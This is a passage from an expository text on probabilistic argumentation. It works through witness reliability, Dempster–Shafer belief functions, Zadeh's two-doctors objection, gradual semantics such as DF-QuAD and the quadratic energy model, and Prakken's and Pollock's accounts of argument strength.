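The subtraction removes the contradictory combinations, which imply h only because a contradiction logically implies every statement. There are 2ˢ combinations of s assumptions, so Kohlas and Monney (1993), in *Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning*, search for the smallest sets of assumptions that prove h.

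Probabilistic argumentation contains both logic and ordinary probability as special cases, which is a good reason to take it seriously. If every variable has a probability, the degree of support is the usual Bayesian posterior. If no variable has one, support is 1 when the evidence implies the hypothesis and 0 when it doesn't. A modeller can supply the known probabilities and leave the rest unspecified.

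### Two witnesses

Suppose Anna and Ben each report whether the ferry left this morning. Anna is reliable with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.7, independently of each other. A reliable witness's report is true, but an unreliable witness's report may be true or false, and the modeller knows nothing more about it.

| Who is reliable | Probability | Both say it left | Anna says it left, Ben says it didn't |
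|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.56 | Proves it left | Contradiction |
| Only Anna | 0.24 | Proves it left | Proves it left |
| Only Ben | 0.14 | Proves it left | Proves it didn't |
| Neither | 0.06 | Proves nothing | Proves nothing |

If the two sources agree, the first three rows give their claim a support of 0.94 and a possibility of 1. If they conflict, they can't both be reliable, so the system discards the first row and divides the probabilities of the other rows by their total, 0.44. The claim that the ferry left then has a support of 0.55 and its negation 0.32, while 0.14 supports neither.

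The logical rules can also prevent double counting. If Ben only repeats what Anna told him, both reports depend on the same assumption, that Anna is reliable, so the support stays at 0.8.

A Bayesian also has to specify how the witnesses answer when they are unreliable. In one common model, they answer at random. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) includes this model among its special cases. Anna is then right 90% of the time and Ben 85%. Starting from a probability of 0.5, their conflicting reports give a probability of 0.61 that the ferry left. Splitting the uncommitted 0.14 equally between the two sides gives exactly the same number.

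The two results match only when the witnesses conflict. When they agree, the Bayesian model gives 0.98, but splitting the uncommitted 0.06 gives 0.97. If unreliable witnesses answer at random, two reliable witnesses always agree and any other pair agrees half the time, so agreement is evidence that both are reliable. The system can't use this evidence without a model of how unreliable witnesses behave.

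Which answer is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose a taxi driver can earn $10 by meeting the ferry, but the trip costs $6 whether or not it comes. The trip pays if the probability that the ferry comes is above 0.6. At about 0.61, the driver expects to gain 14 cents and should go. Support and possibility give a range, from an expected loss of 55 cents if the uncommitted part counts entirely against the ferry coming to an expected gain of 82 cents if it counts entirely in favour. The driver can see from this range that the decision depends on an assumption about unreliable witnesses, and that it may be worth calling the harbour first. If nobody answers, the driver still has to choose, and the range doesn't settle which option is better. If the trip cost only $5, a support of 0.55 would be enough to justify it without the assumption.

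### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Degrees of support and possibility follow the same mathematics as belief and plausibility in Dempster–Shafer theory. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced the basic construction in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* describes Kohlas and Monney's version, the "theory of hints", as the theory's most developed model.

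The theory distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possible answers. Anna's report puts 0.8 on "it left" and 0.2 on the set "it left or it didn't". With more than two answers, mass can also go to a set that contains several of them but not all, as when a test detects an infection but doesn't identify which of two bacteria caused it. The belief in a claim is the total mass of the sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that don't rule it out.

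Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence. It multiplies their masses, assigns each product to the answers the two sets share, discards the products with no shared answer, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for Anna and Ben. Haenni and Hartmann suggest that the discarded mass, here 0.56, can measure how much the sources conflict.

Denœux (2020) explains a mass by comparison with a randomly coded message. Suppose someone picks a code at random and sends a message in it. If codes with a total chance of 0.8 decode the message as "the ferry left", and the others decode it as an empty statement, the message provides the same evidence as Anna's report. The mass of 0.8 is the chance that the message means "the ferry left", not the probability that the ferry left.

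*A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* lists three advantages of the theory: it measures the quality of the evidence explicitly, it is less likely to demand more precision than an expert has, and it lets people analyse independent bodies of evidence separately. The witness example shows the second advantage most clearly, since an engineer may know how often a sensor fails without knowing what it reports when it fails.

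### No evidence and balanced evidence

The main philosophical argument for degrees of support is that ignorance differs from evenly balanced evidence. Suppose two witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.9, contradict each other about the ferry. Each side then has support 0.47, with only 0.05 uncommitted. Before they testified, each side had support 0 and everything was uncommitted. A Bayesian who starts from an even prior assigns each side 0.5 in both cases. This is the problem of the weight of evidence that Cohen and Pollock raised.

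Straßer and Michajlova illustrate the difference with an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in unknown proportions. For a random draw, red has a support and a possibility of 1/3, while yellow has a support of 0 and a possibility of 2/3. Someone who treats yellow and black alike would give all three colours a probability of 1/3, but people are more willing to bet on red than on yellow.

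In the bent coin case, the Bayesian reply was that weight is reflected in how far new evidence moves a probability. This works for the coin because past tosses affect how much we can learn from the next one, but it doesn't work for the ferry. A new witness who is right 90% of the time raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, whether the 0.5 came from no witnesses or from two who contradicted each other.

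A Bayesian can answer that the difference no longer matters here, and degrees of support partly confirm this. A third witness with a reliability of 0.8 brings the support to 0.80 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. The amount of earlier evidence therefore makes little difference to what anyone should bet on the ferry.

Another reply is to use a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of estimating the probability that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 may have no reason to prefer that number to 0.75001. A person with little evidence might instead use the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If that is the starting range for the ferry, the report of a witness who is right 90% of the time changes it to between 0.5 and 0.99.

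Total ignorance seems to require the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1, and Bayes' rule then leaves that range unchanged after any number of fallible witnesses, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids it. Degrees of support avoid it too, since Anna's report alone raises the support from 0 to 0.8. But they don't depend on how probable the claim was to begin with, which can be a serious omission.

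### The missing base rate

Kohlas and Monney open with the example of a burglar alarm. Something other than a burglar, such as an earthquake, may set the alarm off, and the probability that such a cause is present is 0.01. The alarm stays silent if there is neither a burglar nor another cause. When it sounds, there must be a burglary unless another cause is present. The probability that no other cause is present is 0.99, so burglary has a support of 0.99 and a possibility of 1.

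Suppose we also know that the probability of a burglary on a given night is 1 in 10,000, as in Heckerman's version of the alarm. The alarm rules out a night with neither cause. That leaves burglary (probability 0.0001) and another cause without burglary (probability about 0.01). The support for burglary is now 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.01.

The system gives the right answer once it has the base rate, but nothing in its earlier answer, a range from 0.99 to 1, showed that anything was missing. The system computed that range without a base rate, which is different from allowing for every possible base rate, so anyone who reads the range as limits on the probability of a burglary will be badly wrong.

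The witness example has a similar gap. In one of the 21 models of information sources that Haenni and Hartmann describe, the source is in effect a witness who says yes whenever he is unreliable. If Ben is like this, his "no" shows that he is reliable, so the ferry certainly didn't leave, even though the support for its having left was 0.55. If unreliable witnesses instead always say the opposite of the truth, two agreeing reports give a probability of 0.90 from an even prior, which is below the support of 0.94. Degrees of support are therefore limits on the probability only under the system's implicit assumption that the reports carry no information about who is reliable, apart from ruling out contradictions.

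### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors examine a patient. The first gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The combinations are:

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | Concussion | 0.9801 | None |
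| Meningitis | Tumour | 0.0099 | None |
| Tumour | Concussion | 0.0099 | None |
| Tumour | Tumour | 0.0001 | Tumour |

Dempster's rule discards the first three rows and rescales the last one to 1. The result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

According to the R Project's *Zadeh Example*, Haenni replied in 2005 that the model of the situation is at fault. The first doctor rules out concussion and the second rules out meningitis. If both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left, however improbable it seemed. A Bayesian who assumes an even prior and independent evidence might multiply the doctors' probabilities and rescale, which leads to the same conclusion.

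Real doctors make mistakes. If each is reliable with probability 0.9, the rule gives meningitis and concussion a support of 0.47 each and a tumour 0.01, and leaves 0.05 uncommitted. Even at a reliability of 0.999, the support for a tumour is only 0.06. These results are good evidence for Haenni's explanation, but they also show how sensitive the rule is, since a one-in-a-thousand doubt about each doctor's reliability changes a tumour from certain to improbable.

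The R Project's own solution is to suppose that each doctor considered only two diseases, and that the patient has what one or the other diagnosed. The support for "meningitis or concussion" is then 0.98, and the possibility of a tumour is 0.02. This answer is sensible, but it comes from combining the opinions with "or", a different way of pooling them.

Some critics blame Dempster's rule rather than the modeller. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues that the rule can let one source determine the result regardless of the others and cannot manage conflict between sources, and it prefers another rule, PCR5. Zadeh's example alone doesn't establish that the rule is at fault, because the absurd result disappears once the model allows for mistakes. The example does show that modellers should assess each source's reliability before applying the rule.

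### Joining degrees of support to argument graphs

Haenni's system calculates support for claims but doesn't use Dung's extensions to choose between arguments. Straßer and Michajlova combine the two in a framework where an argument is a set of assumptions with a conclusion that follows from them. They also allow for higher-order uncertainty, in which the probabilities are only partly known. An argument's support is then the lowest probability its assumptions can have, and its possibility is the highest probability that its conclusion is not ruled out.

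In one example, two witnesses agree on one point and disagree on another. For instance, both might report seeing a suspect at the harbour, one before noon and the other after. The witnesses are reliable with probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4. If they had agreed on everything, the support for the claim that the suspect was at the harbour would be 0.92. Because they contradict each other about the time, at least one is unreliable, and the support falls to 0.83.

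To decide which attacks succeed, the framework needs a single strength for each argument. Straßer and Michajlova compare several ways to calculate one from support and possibility. Suppose a second conference will allow online attendance if and only if there is a COVID wave, so the argument that it will has support and possibility of 0.7. For the first conference they were 0.7 and 1. Taking the average makes the argument for the first conference stronger, at 0.85 against 0.70. Another measure rewards precision by multiplying the average by 1 minus the gap between support and possibility, which makes the same argument weaker, at 0.595 against 0.70. The choice between these measures depends on whether ignorance should count against an argument, which can't be decided from the probabilities alone.

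Accepting every argument above a threshold can also lead to a contradiction. Take two roads. The probability that only the first is open is 0.40, that only the second is open 0.40, that both are open 0.15 and that neither is open 0.05. Three claims then have a probability above 0.5:

- The first road is open (0.55).
- The second road is open (0.55).
- The roads are not both open (0.85).

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If we apply Dung's definitions directly, we still accept all three. One argument concludes that the first road is closed, because the second is open and they are not both open. Its strength is only 0.40, so it cannot defeat the stronger argument that the first road is open.

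Straßer and Michajlova's solution is the hyper-argument, which groups several arguments and attacks anything inconsistent with their combined conclusions, whatever its strength. Someone who accepts that each road is open then cannot also accept that at least one is closed. This guarantees that the accepted conclusions are consistent, but they can still be improbable together. For example, the definitions allow a set containing the claims that the first road is open and that the second is open, although the probability that both are open is only 0.15.

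## Strength scores that are not probabilities

Every numerical method so far needs probabilities, if only for an assumption such as "this witness is reliable". Some arguments give little basis for estimating them. Suppose engineers have to decide whether users or the building's management system should control a dining room's ventilation. One argument for user control is that it makes people more satisfied, and one against is that careless users cause losses. The engineers may agree that the first argument matters more, but "user control is the better design" is not an event whose frequency anyone can count. A Bayesian could break the question down into probabilities of outcomes and utilities, as with slippery slopes, but few design teams have the time or the data.

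Pietro Baroni, Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni, Leila Amgoud, Nico Potyka and others have therefore stated principles for how strength should behave, for example that a new objection should never make a claim stronger, and looked for formulas that satisfy them. Such a formula, called a gradual semantics, computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each argument from its starting score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

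### Graphs with starting scores

The formulas work on a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a starting score for each argument. "Bipolar" refers to having supports as well as attacks. The starting score is how strong an argument is before anyone considers the others. In *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018) mention that this score could be based on the authority of a source or the votes an argument has received.

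*A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) includes an example about buying shares. In a variation on that example, the claim that a company's new phone will sell well has a starting score of 0.5. Two arguments support the claim: the company has announced many preorders (0.8), and a newspaper reports strong demand (0.6). A third argument, that the price is too high (0.7), attacks it.

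### The DF-QuAD rule

One of the most popular rules is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. It first combines the strengths v of all the supporters into one number S, and those of all the attackers into another number A:

S = 1 − ∏(1 − v), over the supporters

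A = 1 − ∏(1 − v), over the attackers

Without supporters S is 0, and without attackers A is 0. The rule then moves the starting score b up or down in proportion to the difference:

strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if S is at least A

strength = b − b × (A − S), if A is larger

Nothing attacks or supports the three arguments about the phone, so they keep their starting scores. The supporters' scores combine to S = 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, and the single attacker gives A = 0.7. The difference is 0.22, so the claim's score moves 22% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.61.

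In a longer dispute, the calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, then moves on to the arguments they attack or support. If every argument in the drug-trial graph starts at 1, then C (the dropout report concerned another trial) stays at 1, B (many patients dropped out) falls to 0 and A (the drug is safe) stays at 1. This matches the grounded extension, as it does for any acyclic graph that contains only attacks. But if C is only a rumour and starts at 0.1, B ends at 0.9 and A at 0.1.

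DF-QuAD combines and subtracts evidence in the same way as the first version of MYCIN, so a single strong attacking argument can again cancel most of the effect of many supporting arguments. For example, nine supporting arguments of strength 0.54 each raise a claim's strength from 0.5 to nearly 1, and adding one attacking argument of strength 0.8 lowers it to 0.60.

### Principles for strength

Baroni and colleagues collected 29 properties that researchers had proposed for such rules and showed that two principles, balance and monotonicity, imply them all. Balance means that an argument should keep its starting score if its attackers and supporters are equally strong, should not end up above that score if the attackers are stronger, and should not end up below it if the supporters are stronger. Monotonicity means that a higher starting score, stronger supporters or weaker attackers should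 never lower an argument's strength. Strict monotonicity requires any such change to raise the strength, with some exceptions at 0 and 1.

Rago and colleagues also wanted small changes to have small effects in DF-QuAD, because an older rule called QuAD lacked this property. In their ventilation example, user control starts at 0.5, and a supporter of 0.9 raises it to 0.95. Adding the objection about careless users, which has a strength of only 0.2, lowers the score to 0.675 under QuAD and 0.85 under DF-QuAD. QuAD averages a score based on the supporters alone with one based on the attackers alone, so even an objection with a strength barely above 0 would have cut the score to about 0.725. Rago and colleagues consider such a drop disproportionate in engineering, though perhaps not in online democracy.

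DF-QuAD satisfies balance and monotonicity but not strict monotonicity, because an argument with a strength of 1 makes all the others on its side irrelevant. If a claim has one supporter and one attacker, both of strength 1, it keeps its starting score, and adding a second attacker changes nothing. DF-QuAD also lacks what Potyka calls open-mindedness, which means that enough strong arguments can move any claim arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. In the phone example, the objection about the price limits the claim to 0.65, however many supporters are added.

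### The quadratic energy model

Potyka's quadratic energy model avoids both problems by adding strengths instead of multiplying them. Let E be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers', and let h = E²/(1 + E²). The strength is b + (1 − b) × h if E is positive and b − b × h if E is negative. For the phone, E is 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.7, so h is 0.33 and the claim's final strength is 0.66 instead of 0.61.

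| Principle | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes |
| No jumps under small changes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | No | Yes |
| Open-mindedness | No | Yes |

DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model sometimes disagree about whether to accept a claim. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of 0.9 and three attackers of 0.5. DF-QuAD gives it 0.51 and the quadratic energy model gives it 0.37, so a system that accepts claims above 0.5 would accept it only under DF-QuAD. Balance doesn't determine which verdict is right, because it applies only when each argument on one side can be matched with a different argument on the other that is at least as strong. That isn't possible here in either direction, since the supporter is stronger than any attacker but there are more attackers.

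Researchers often choose between rules by looking for examples with odd results, which can mislead them. For example, the quadratic energy model gives the same answer for 2 attackers and no supporters as for 102 attackers and 100 supporters, if all have strength 1. Bayes' rule does the same for independent pieces of evidence of equal weight, because the hundred on each side cancel out and the remaining two count in full. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) object to the model's result in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. They think that a nearly even split should leave a claim close to its starting score, and propose new rules that do this.

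In *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Potyka and Booth raise a more convincing problem: many weak arguments can add up to a very strong one. If 100 film reviewers found the acting okay, and each review therefore supports "the acting was great" with a strength of 0.1, both rules raise the claim's strength from 0.5 to above 0.99.

### Graphs with cycles

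If the graph has no cycles, one pass through it is enough to compute every strength. In a cycle, each argument's strength depends on itself, so none can be computed first. The usual method sets every strength to its starting score, updates them all at once, and repeats the update until they stop changing.

Sometimes the values never settle. Suppose C and D attack each other and both start at 1. Under DF-QuAD, the first update sends both to 0. Neither attack then has any effect, so the second update sends both back to 1, and they alternate forever. If both start at 0.5, they settle at one third. Under the quadratic energy model, C and D settle at 0.68 when both start at 1.

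Cycles are hard to avoid when a program evaluates sources and claims together, because trustworthy sources make a claim more believable and believable claims make a source more trustworthy. Potyka and Booth show a small graph of this kind with four sources, on which the scores settle under the quadratic energy model but never under DF-QuAD. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (Potyka, 2019) gives an example with two arguments that each attack themselves and support the other. With starting scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores end up jumping between two states under both models.

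Potyka proves that strengths settle under DF-QuAD if no argument has more than one attacker or supporter in total and all starting scores are strictly between 0 and 1. This covers few real disputes. Scaling down the effect of attackers and supporters can extend the guarantee, but it also keeps the strengths closer to the starting scores. Under the quadratic energy model, one attacker of 0.9 reduces an argument from 0.9 to 0.50. If the modeller divides E by 5 to help the strengths settle, the same attacker only reduces it to 0.87.

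A better remedy is to move the strengths gradually towards their updated values. Under DF-QuAD, C and D then fall from 1 to 0.5 and stay there. Potyka and Booth know of no graph on which this continuous version fails to settle, but they have no proof that it always does.

### What a strength of 0.61 means

The main weakness of these scores is that there is no agreement on what they measure. A strength of 0.61 doesn't mean that the phone has a 61% chance of selling well. Starting scores can come from votes, likes, reputations or a modeller's impression, and the rule processes them all the same way.

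Potyka's tutorial suggests basing an expert's starting score on their track record. The score is the share of the expert's past assessments that were right, after adding a few imaginary cases so that a short record doesn't count for too much. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, an expert who was right five times and wrong twice gets 6/9, or 0.67. An expert who is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, whatever the true answer, does no better than a coin toss, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the expert's support should change nothing. But a supporter with a score of 0.5 raises a claim's score from 0.5 to 0.75 under DF-QuAD and to 0.60 under the quadratic energy model. Support from an expert who is right only 10% of the time is good evidence against a claim, but it still raises the claim's score a little. A modeller could rescale the scores so that coin-tossing counts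 as 0, but this requires deciding what the scores measure, which the principles don't define.

In a gradual semantics, an argument's strength also affects other arguments only in the direction of the arrows. If the phone sells badly, a Bayesian network can assign a lower reliability to the newspaper that reported strong demand, as it did for the toxicologist who had called a harmful dye harmless. In a gradual semantics, the newspaper's report supports the claim, but the claim doesn't affect the report unless the modeller adds an arrow back, which creates a cycle.

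Double counting is also a problem here. Suppose the newspaper took its story from the company's preorder announcement. Its report then adds no evidence, yet removing it lowers the claim's strength from 0.61 to 0.55 under DF-QuAD and from 0.66 to 0.505 under the quadratic energy model. In this example, the copy inflates the claim more under the rule that satisfies more of the principles. Strict monotonicity requires the copy to raise the claim's strength, because the principle depends only on how strong the supporters are, not on where they come from.

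In 2018, Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues proposed a gradual semantics that accounts for similarity between arguments. But similarity is an imperfect substitute for a shared source, as Bara found when filtering similar reports. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) instead puts a weight between 0 and 1 on each arrow and multiplies the supporter's or attacker's strength by it. The claim's strength is 0.55 if the newspaper's arrow has a weight of 0, and 0.58 if the weight is 0.5 because the reporter also visited a few shops. This works well if the modeller knows about the shared source and can say how much of the report is new.

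### Transparency instead of calibration

Defenders of gradual semantics can reply that they never promised a calibrated probability. In *ArgLLM-App*, Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) want decisions that are "faithfully explainable to and contestable by humans". A language model writes the arguments and suggests their starting scores, and the user can change a score with a slider or add an attacking or supporting argument. Anyone who knows where the newspaper got its story can attack its report with an argument of strength 1. The report's strength then falls to 0 and the claim's to 0.55, and everybody can see why. A user told only that the phone has a 61% chance of success has no argument to attack.

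This is a good reply for questions like how to ventilate a dining room, where no later observation will show that 0.85 was the wrong score. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues argue that it is misguided to search for a universally best method of decision support, and that we should compare methods in context, including the assumptions they start from. It would also be reasonable to use the scores only to show which arguments a decision depends on.

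The reply is much weaker for factual claims, because people are bound to read the scores as probabilities. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, used DF-QuAD to check claims, counted a claim as true if its strength was above 0.5, and calculated Brier scores with the strength as the predicted probability. That test is sensible, but it judges the strengths as probabilities, which is the standard that the reply sets aside. Transparency also doesn't reveal mistakes caused by information missing from the graph. A user who doesn't know that the newspaper copied the company will see two supporters and a correct calculation.

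Being able to change the scores also has a drawback. Rago and colleagues show that a DF-QuAD user can start from a desired result and work backwards to scores that produce it. In the ventilation example, the management system scores 0.925, and user control scores 0.85 if the objection about careless users has a strength of 0.2. Lowering that strength to 0.05 produces a tie, and lowering it further puts user control ahead. They present this as a useful feature for engineers whose intuition disagrees with the result, but warn against it where manipulation could be a problem. An engineer who thinks 0.2 was right can see what a colleague changed, but neither can show that the other's number is wrong without an agreed meaning for the scores.

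## Can probabilities settle a conflict between arguments?

Choosing the more probable of two conflicting arguments gives wrong answers even in simple cases. Prakken showed this for arguments that use statistical generalisations, such as "people who live in Denmark usually speak Danish", where the two probabilities often describe different groups. The approach is attractive because it seems to solve two problems: the scores of a gradual semantics have no agreed meaning, and somebody has to supply the ranking of arguments that ASPIC+ needs.

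### Strength as a product

Prakken measures an argument's strength by the probability that all its premises and conclusions, including the intermediate ones, are true together. Prakken rejects a more obvious measure, the probability of the conclusion given the premises, because it ignores the steps in between. Suppose one person argues that Bart is Dutch, so he presumably likes cycling, so he is presumably healthy. Another argues from the same premise to the same conclusion, but by way of swimming. The rejected measure gives both arguments the same strength, even if swimmers are healthier than cyclists.

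Calculating this probability usually takes numbers that nobody has. Suppose a walker sees smoke, that the walker's observations are right 90% of the time, and that 80% of smoke comes from a fire. Then:

P(smoke and fire | seen) = P(smoke | seen) × P(fire | smoke and seen)

The first factor is 0.9. The second is unknown, because the 80% covers all smoke, not just smoke that this walker sees. Prakken therefore assumes that, given the premises of a step, its conclusion is independent of everything else. This makes the second factor 0.8 and the argument's strength 0.72. In general, an argument's internal strength is the product of the strengths of the rules it uses. Strict rules and premises that are certain count as 1, and every defeasible rule has a strength between 0.5 and 1.

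The assumption fails if the walker has just entered a theatre, where most visible smoke comes from a machine. Prakken defends the assumption as a default that holds until there is information to the contrary. Someone who states the rule "where there is smoke, there is fire" presumably knows of no further condition, and chaining such rules would be hard to justify without the assumption.

*Syntactic reasoning with conditional probabilities in deductive argumentation* (Hunter and Potyka, 2023) avoids the assumption by calculating ranges. If one statement has a probability of 0.9, and a second has a probability of 0.9 given the first, the second's probability is between 0.81 and 0.91. The result is a range because we don't know how probable the second statement is if the first is false. Two more steps of 0.9 widen the range to between 0.66 and 1. The lower limits are the same products as before,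 but they are only safe if each conditional probability already reflects everything known about the case, which the 0.8 in the theatre example does not.

### Danish speakers in Denmark

Suppose that 90% of people who live in Denmark speak Danish, but that 75% of the English-speaking academics who live there do not. Two arguments apply to one of these academics:

- She lives in Denmark, so she presumably speaks Danish (0.9).
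- She is an English-speaking academic in Denmark, so she presumably doesn't (0.75).

The first argument is stronger, but it is the wrong one to follow, because three out of four people like her don't speak Danish.

Suppose a population of 10,000 residents includes 9,000 Danish speakers and 200 English-speaking academics, 50 of whom speak Danish. Both statistics are then correct. But applying the 90% to an academic assumes that academics speak Danish as often as everybody else, in which case 180 of the 200 would speak it. Under the second argument, only 50 do. The strengths 0.9 and 0.75 therefore rest on contradictory assumptions about the same 200 people, and comparing them can't show which assumption is right.

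We should use the statistic for the narrower group because a probability has to take account of all the evidence. We know that this woman lives in Denmark and is an English-speaking academic, so we need the share of Danish speakers among English-speaking academics in Denmark. The second statistic gives that share, 25%. Prakken makes the same point with penguins in *On Relating Abstract and Structured Probabilistic Argumentation*. If 90% of birds can fly and 80% of penguins can't, we should expect a penguin not to fly.

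In Pollock's (2001) *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, a different known rate in a narrower group undercuts the inference from the wider one. The narrower rate therefore matters even when both arguments have the same conclusion. If 60% of the academics spoke Danish, the right figure for this woman would be 0.6, not 0.9. Pollock doubts that more specific arguments win in general, and limits the principle to a few kinds of reasoning, including reasoning from statistics, that require all the evidence.

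An argument graph doesn't automatically favour the most specific argument. In an example from Hunter and Potyka, 72% of people over 80 have high blood pressure, compared with 25% of those who take medicine for it and 12% of those who take one particular drug. The three arguments based on these figures attack each other. To favour the most specific one, the modeller adds a second layer of probabilities, giving the three studies weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Another way is to rank the groups by how specific they are. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet, 2026) describes a reasoning program called GK in which rules about a specific class can take priority over rules about a general one.

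The principle also assumes that the narrower rate is well established. If the 75% came from a sample of only four academics, the figure for all residents would still deserve some weight.

### Quakers and Republicans

Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, and neither group contains the other. Suppose 70% of Quakers are pacifists and 80% of Republicans are not. Ranking the two arguments by strength then favours the conclusion that Nixon was not a pacifist.

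The two percentages don't determine the share of pacifists among people who are both Quakers and Republicans, which is the figure we need. If there are 1,000 Quakers, 10,000 Republicans and only ten people who are both, anywhere from none to all ten could be pacifists. Prakken concludes that regarding both arguments as defensible is just as rational as preferring the stronger one. In Dung's terms, each argument would belong to a different preferred extension. Prakken allows that preferring the stronger argument might still be a useful rule of thumb in some practical cases, but sees no reason for a theory to require it.

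A Bayesian can go further by adding an assumption, for example that being a Quaker and being a Republican are independent among pacifists and also among non-pacifists. The odds that Nixon was a pacifist are then the odds for Quakers times the odds for Republicans, divided by the odds for the whole population. The answer depends heavily on that last number:

| Pacifists in the whole population | Probability that Nixon was a pacifist |
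|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.84 |

In the second row, Republicans are pacifists as often as everyone else, so being a Republican is no evidence either way. In the third row, they are pacifists twice as often as everyone else, so being a Republican is evidence for pacifism, even though 80% of Republicans are not pacifists. A strength of 0.8 therefore doesn't even determine whether being a Republican is evidence for or against pacifism.

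### Contradictory assumptions in general

Prakken proves that the assumptions behind two arguments contradict each other whenever one rebuts the other. Suppose one argument's last rule leads from the premises S to a conclusion, and the other's leads from the premises T to its negation. By the independence assumption, the first rule's strength is the probability of the conclusion given both S and T, and the second rule's strength is the probability of the negation given both. Both strengths are above 0.5, but the probabilities of a conclusion and its negation can't add up to more than 1.

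Prakken shows that once the conflict is resolved in favor of one side, the accepted arguments are consistent again if their conclusions don't contradict each other and no two rules share a conclusion. The proof represents each statement as a node and draws arrows to it from the premises of the only rule that leads to it. The rule strengths then supply some of the probabilities in a Bayesian network, and every Bayesian network defines a consistent set of probabilities.

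The condition about shared conclusions is necessary. Suppose an alarm is a reason to believe there is smoke, smoke alone suggests a fire with strength 0.8, and smoke together with an alarm suggests a fire with strength 0.95. None of these arguments attacks another, but the first argument for a fire assumes that the alarm makes no difference once there is smoke, and the second contradicts this.

This theorem holds however the conflict was decided, so consistency is no evidence that the right argument was accepted. The set is also consistent if we accept that the academic in Denmark speaks Danish and reject the opposing argument.

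Prakken also tested Hunter and Thimm's conditions on reasonable belief and found that internal strength can violate each of them. In the Danish example, the strengths of two conflicting arguments add up to 1.65, which violates coherence, and both are above 0.5, which violates rationality. An unattacked argument that chains two rules of strength 0.7 has a strength of only 0.49, too low even for the weaker version of foundedness. If every rule has a strength of 0.6, a two-step argument has a strength of 0.36, and a one-step argument against its first step has 0.6. This violates optimism, which requires the two-step argument to have at least 0.4.

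Prakken concludes that the conditions can't all be minimum requirements for rational belief. This is convincing for foundedness, since a long chain of uncertain steps remains uncertain even if nobody can think of an objection. (The conclusion can be more probable than 0.49, because it may be true even if an intermediate step is false.) The failures of coherence and rationality, however, result from the contradictory assumptions, so they are evidence against internal strength rather than against the conditions.

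### One set of probabilities for all arguments

The alternative is to calculate every argument's strength from a single consistent probability distribution over all the statements. Prakken calls the result dialectical strength, and it is still the probability that all of an argument's premises and conclusions are true. For the academic in Denmark, that distribution has to give "she speaks Danish" a probability of 0.25, so the first argument's strength drops from 0.9 to 0.25 and the second's stays at 0.75.

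Coherence and rationality now hold, because two arguments that rebut each other can't both be entirely true, so their strengths can't add up to more than 1. If conflicts are resolved in favor of the stronger argument, any argument with a strength above 0.5 also belongs to every extension, since any argument that rebuts it must be below 0.5. Foundedness holds only for strict arguments, because an unattacked argument that chains two rules of 0.7 can still have a strength of 0.49. Optimism can still fail too.

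These guarantees cover only rebutting attacks. For example, the objection that the ferry clerk was reading an old timetable is compatible with every statement in the clerk's argument, so both arguments can have a high probability without inconsistency.

However, somebody has to supply the distribution. The strengths of the separate rules aren't enough, and for Nixon the distribution would have to include the number that is missing. Prakken doubts that this is feasible in general. Where it is feasible, the distribution already gives the probability of each conclusion, so comparing the arguments isn't needed to find the answer, although the arguments can still help explain it.

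### The weakest link

Pollock thinks multiplying probabilities makes long arguments too weak. By his weakest-link rule, an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step. The two methods agree when an argument has premises that are certain and a single defeasible step, but they can decide a conflict differently. If an argument with three steps of 0.9 conflicts with an argument with one step of 0.8, the longer argument loses under multiplication (0.73 to 0.8) but wins under the weakest-link rule (0.9 to 0.8).

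Pollock's main example is an engineer who calculates the size of a bridge girder from 100 independent measurements. If each measurement has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is only 0.37. Pollock argues that, on the probabilistic view, the engineer could never be justified in relying on all of them, yet engineers do this without hesitation.

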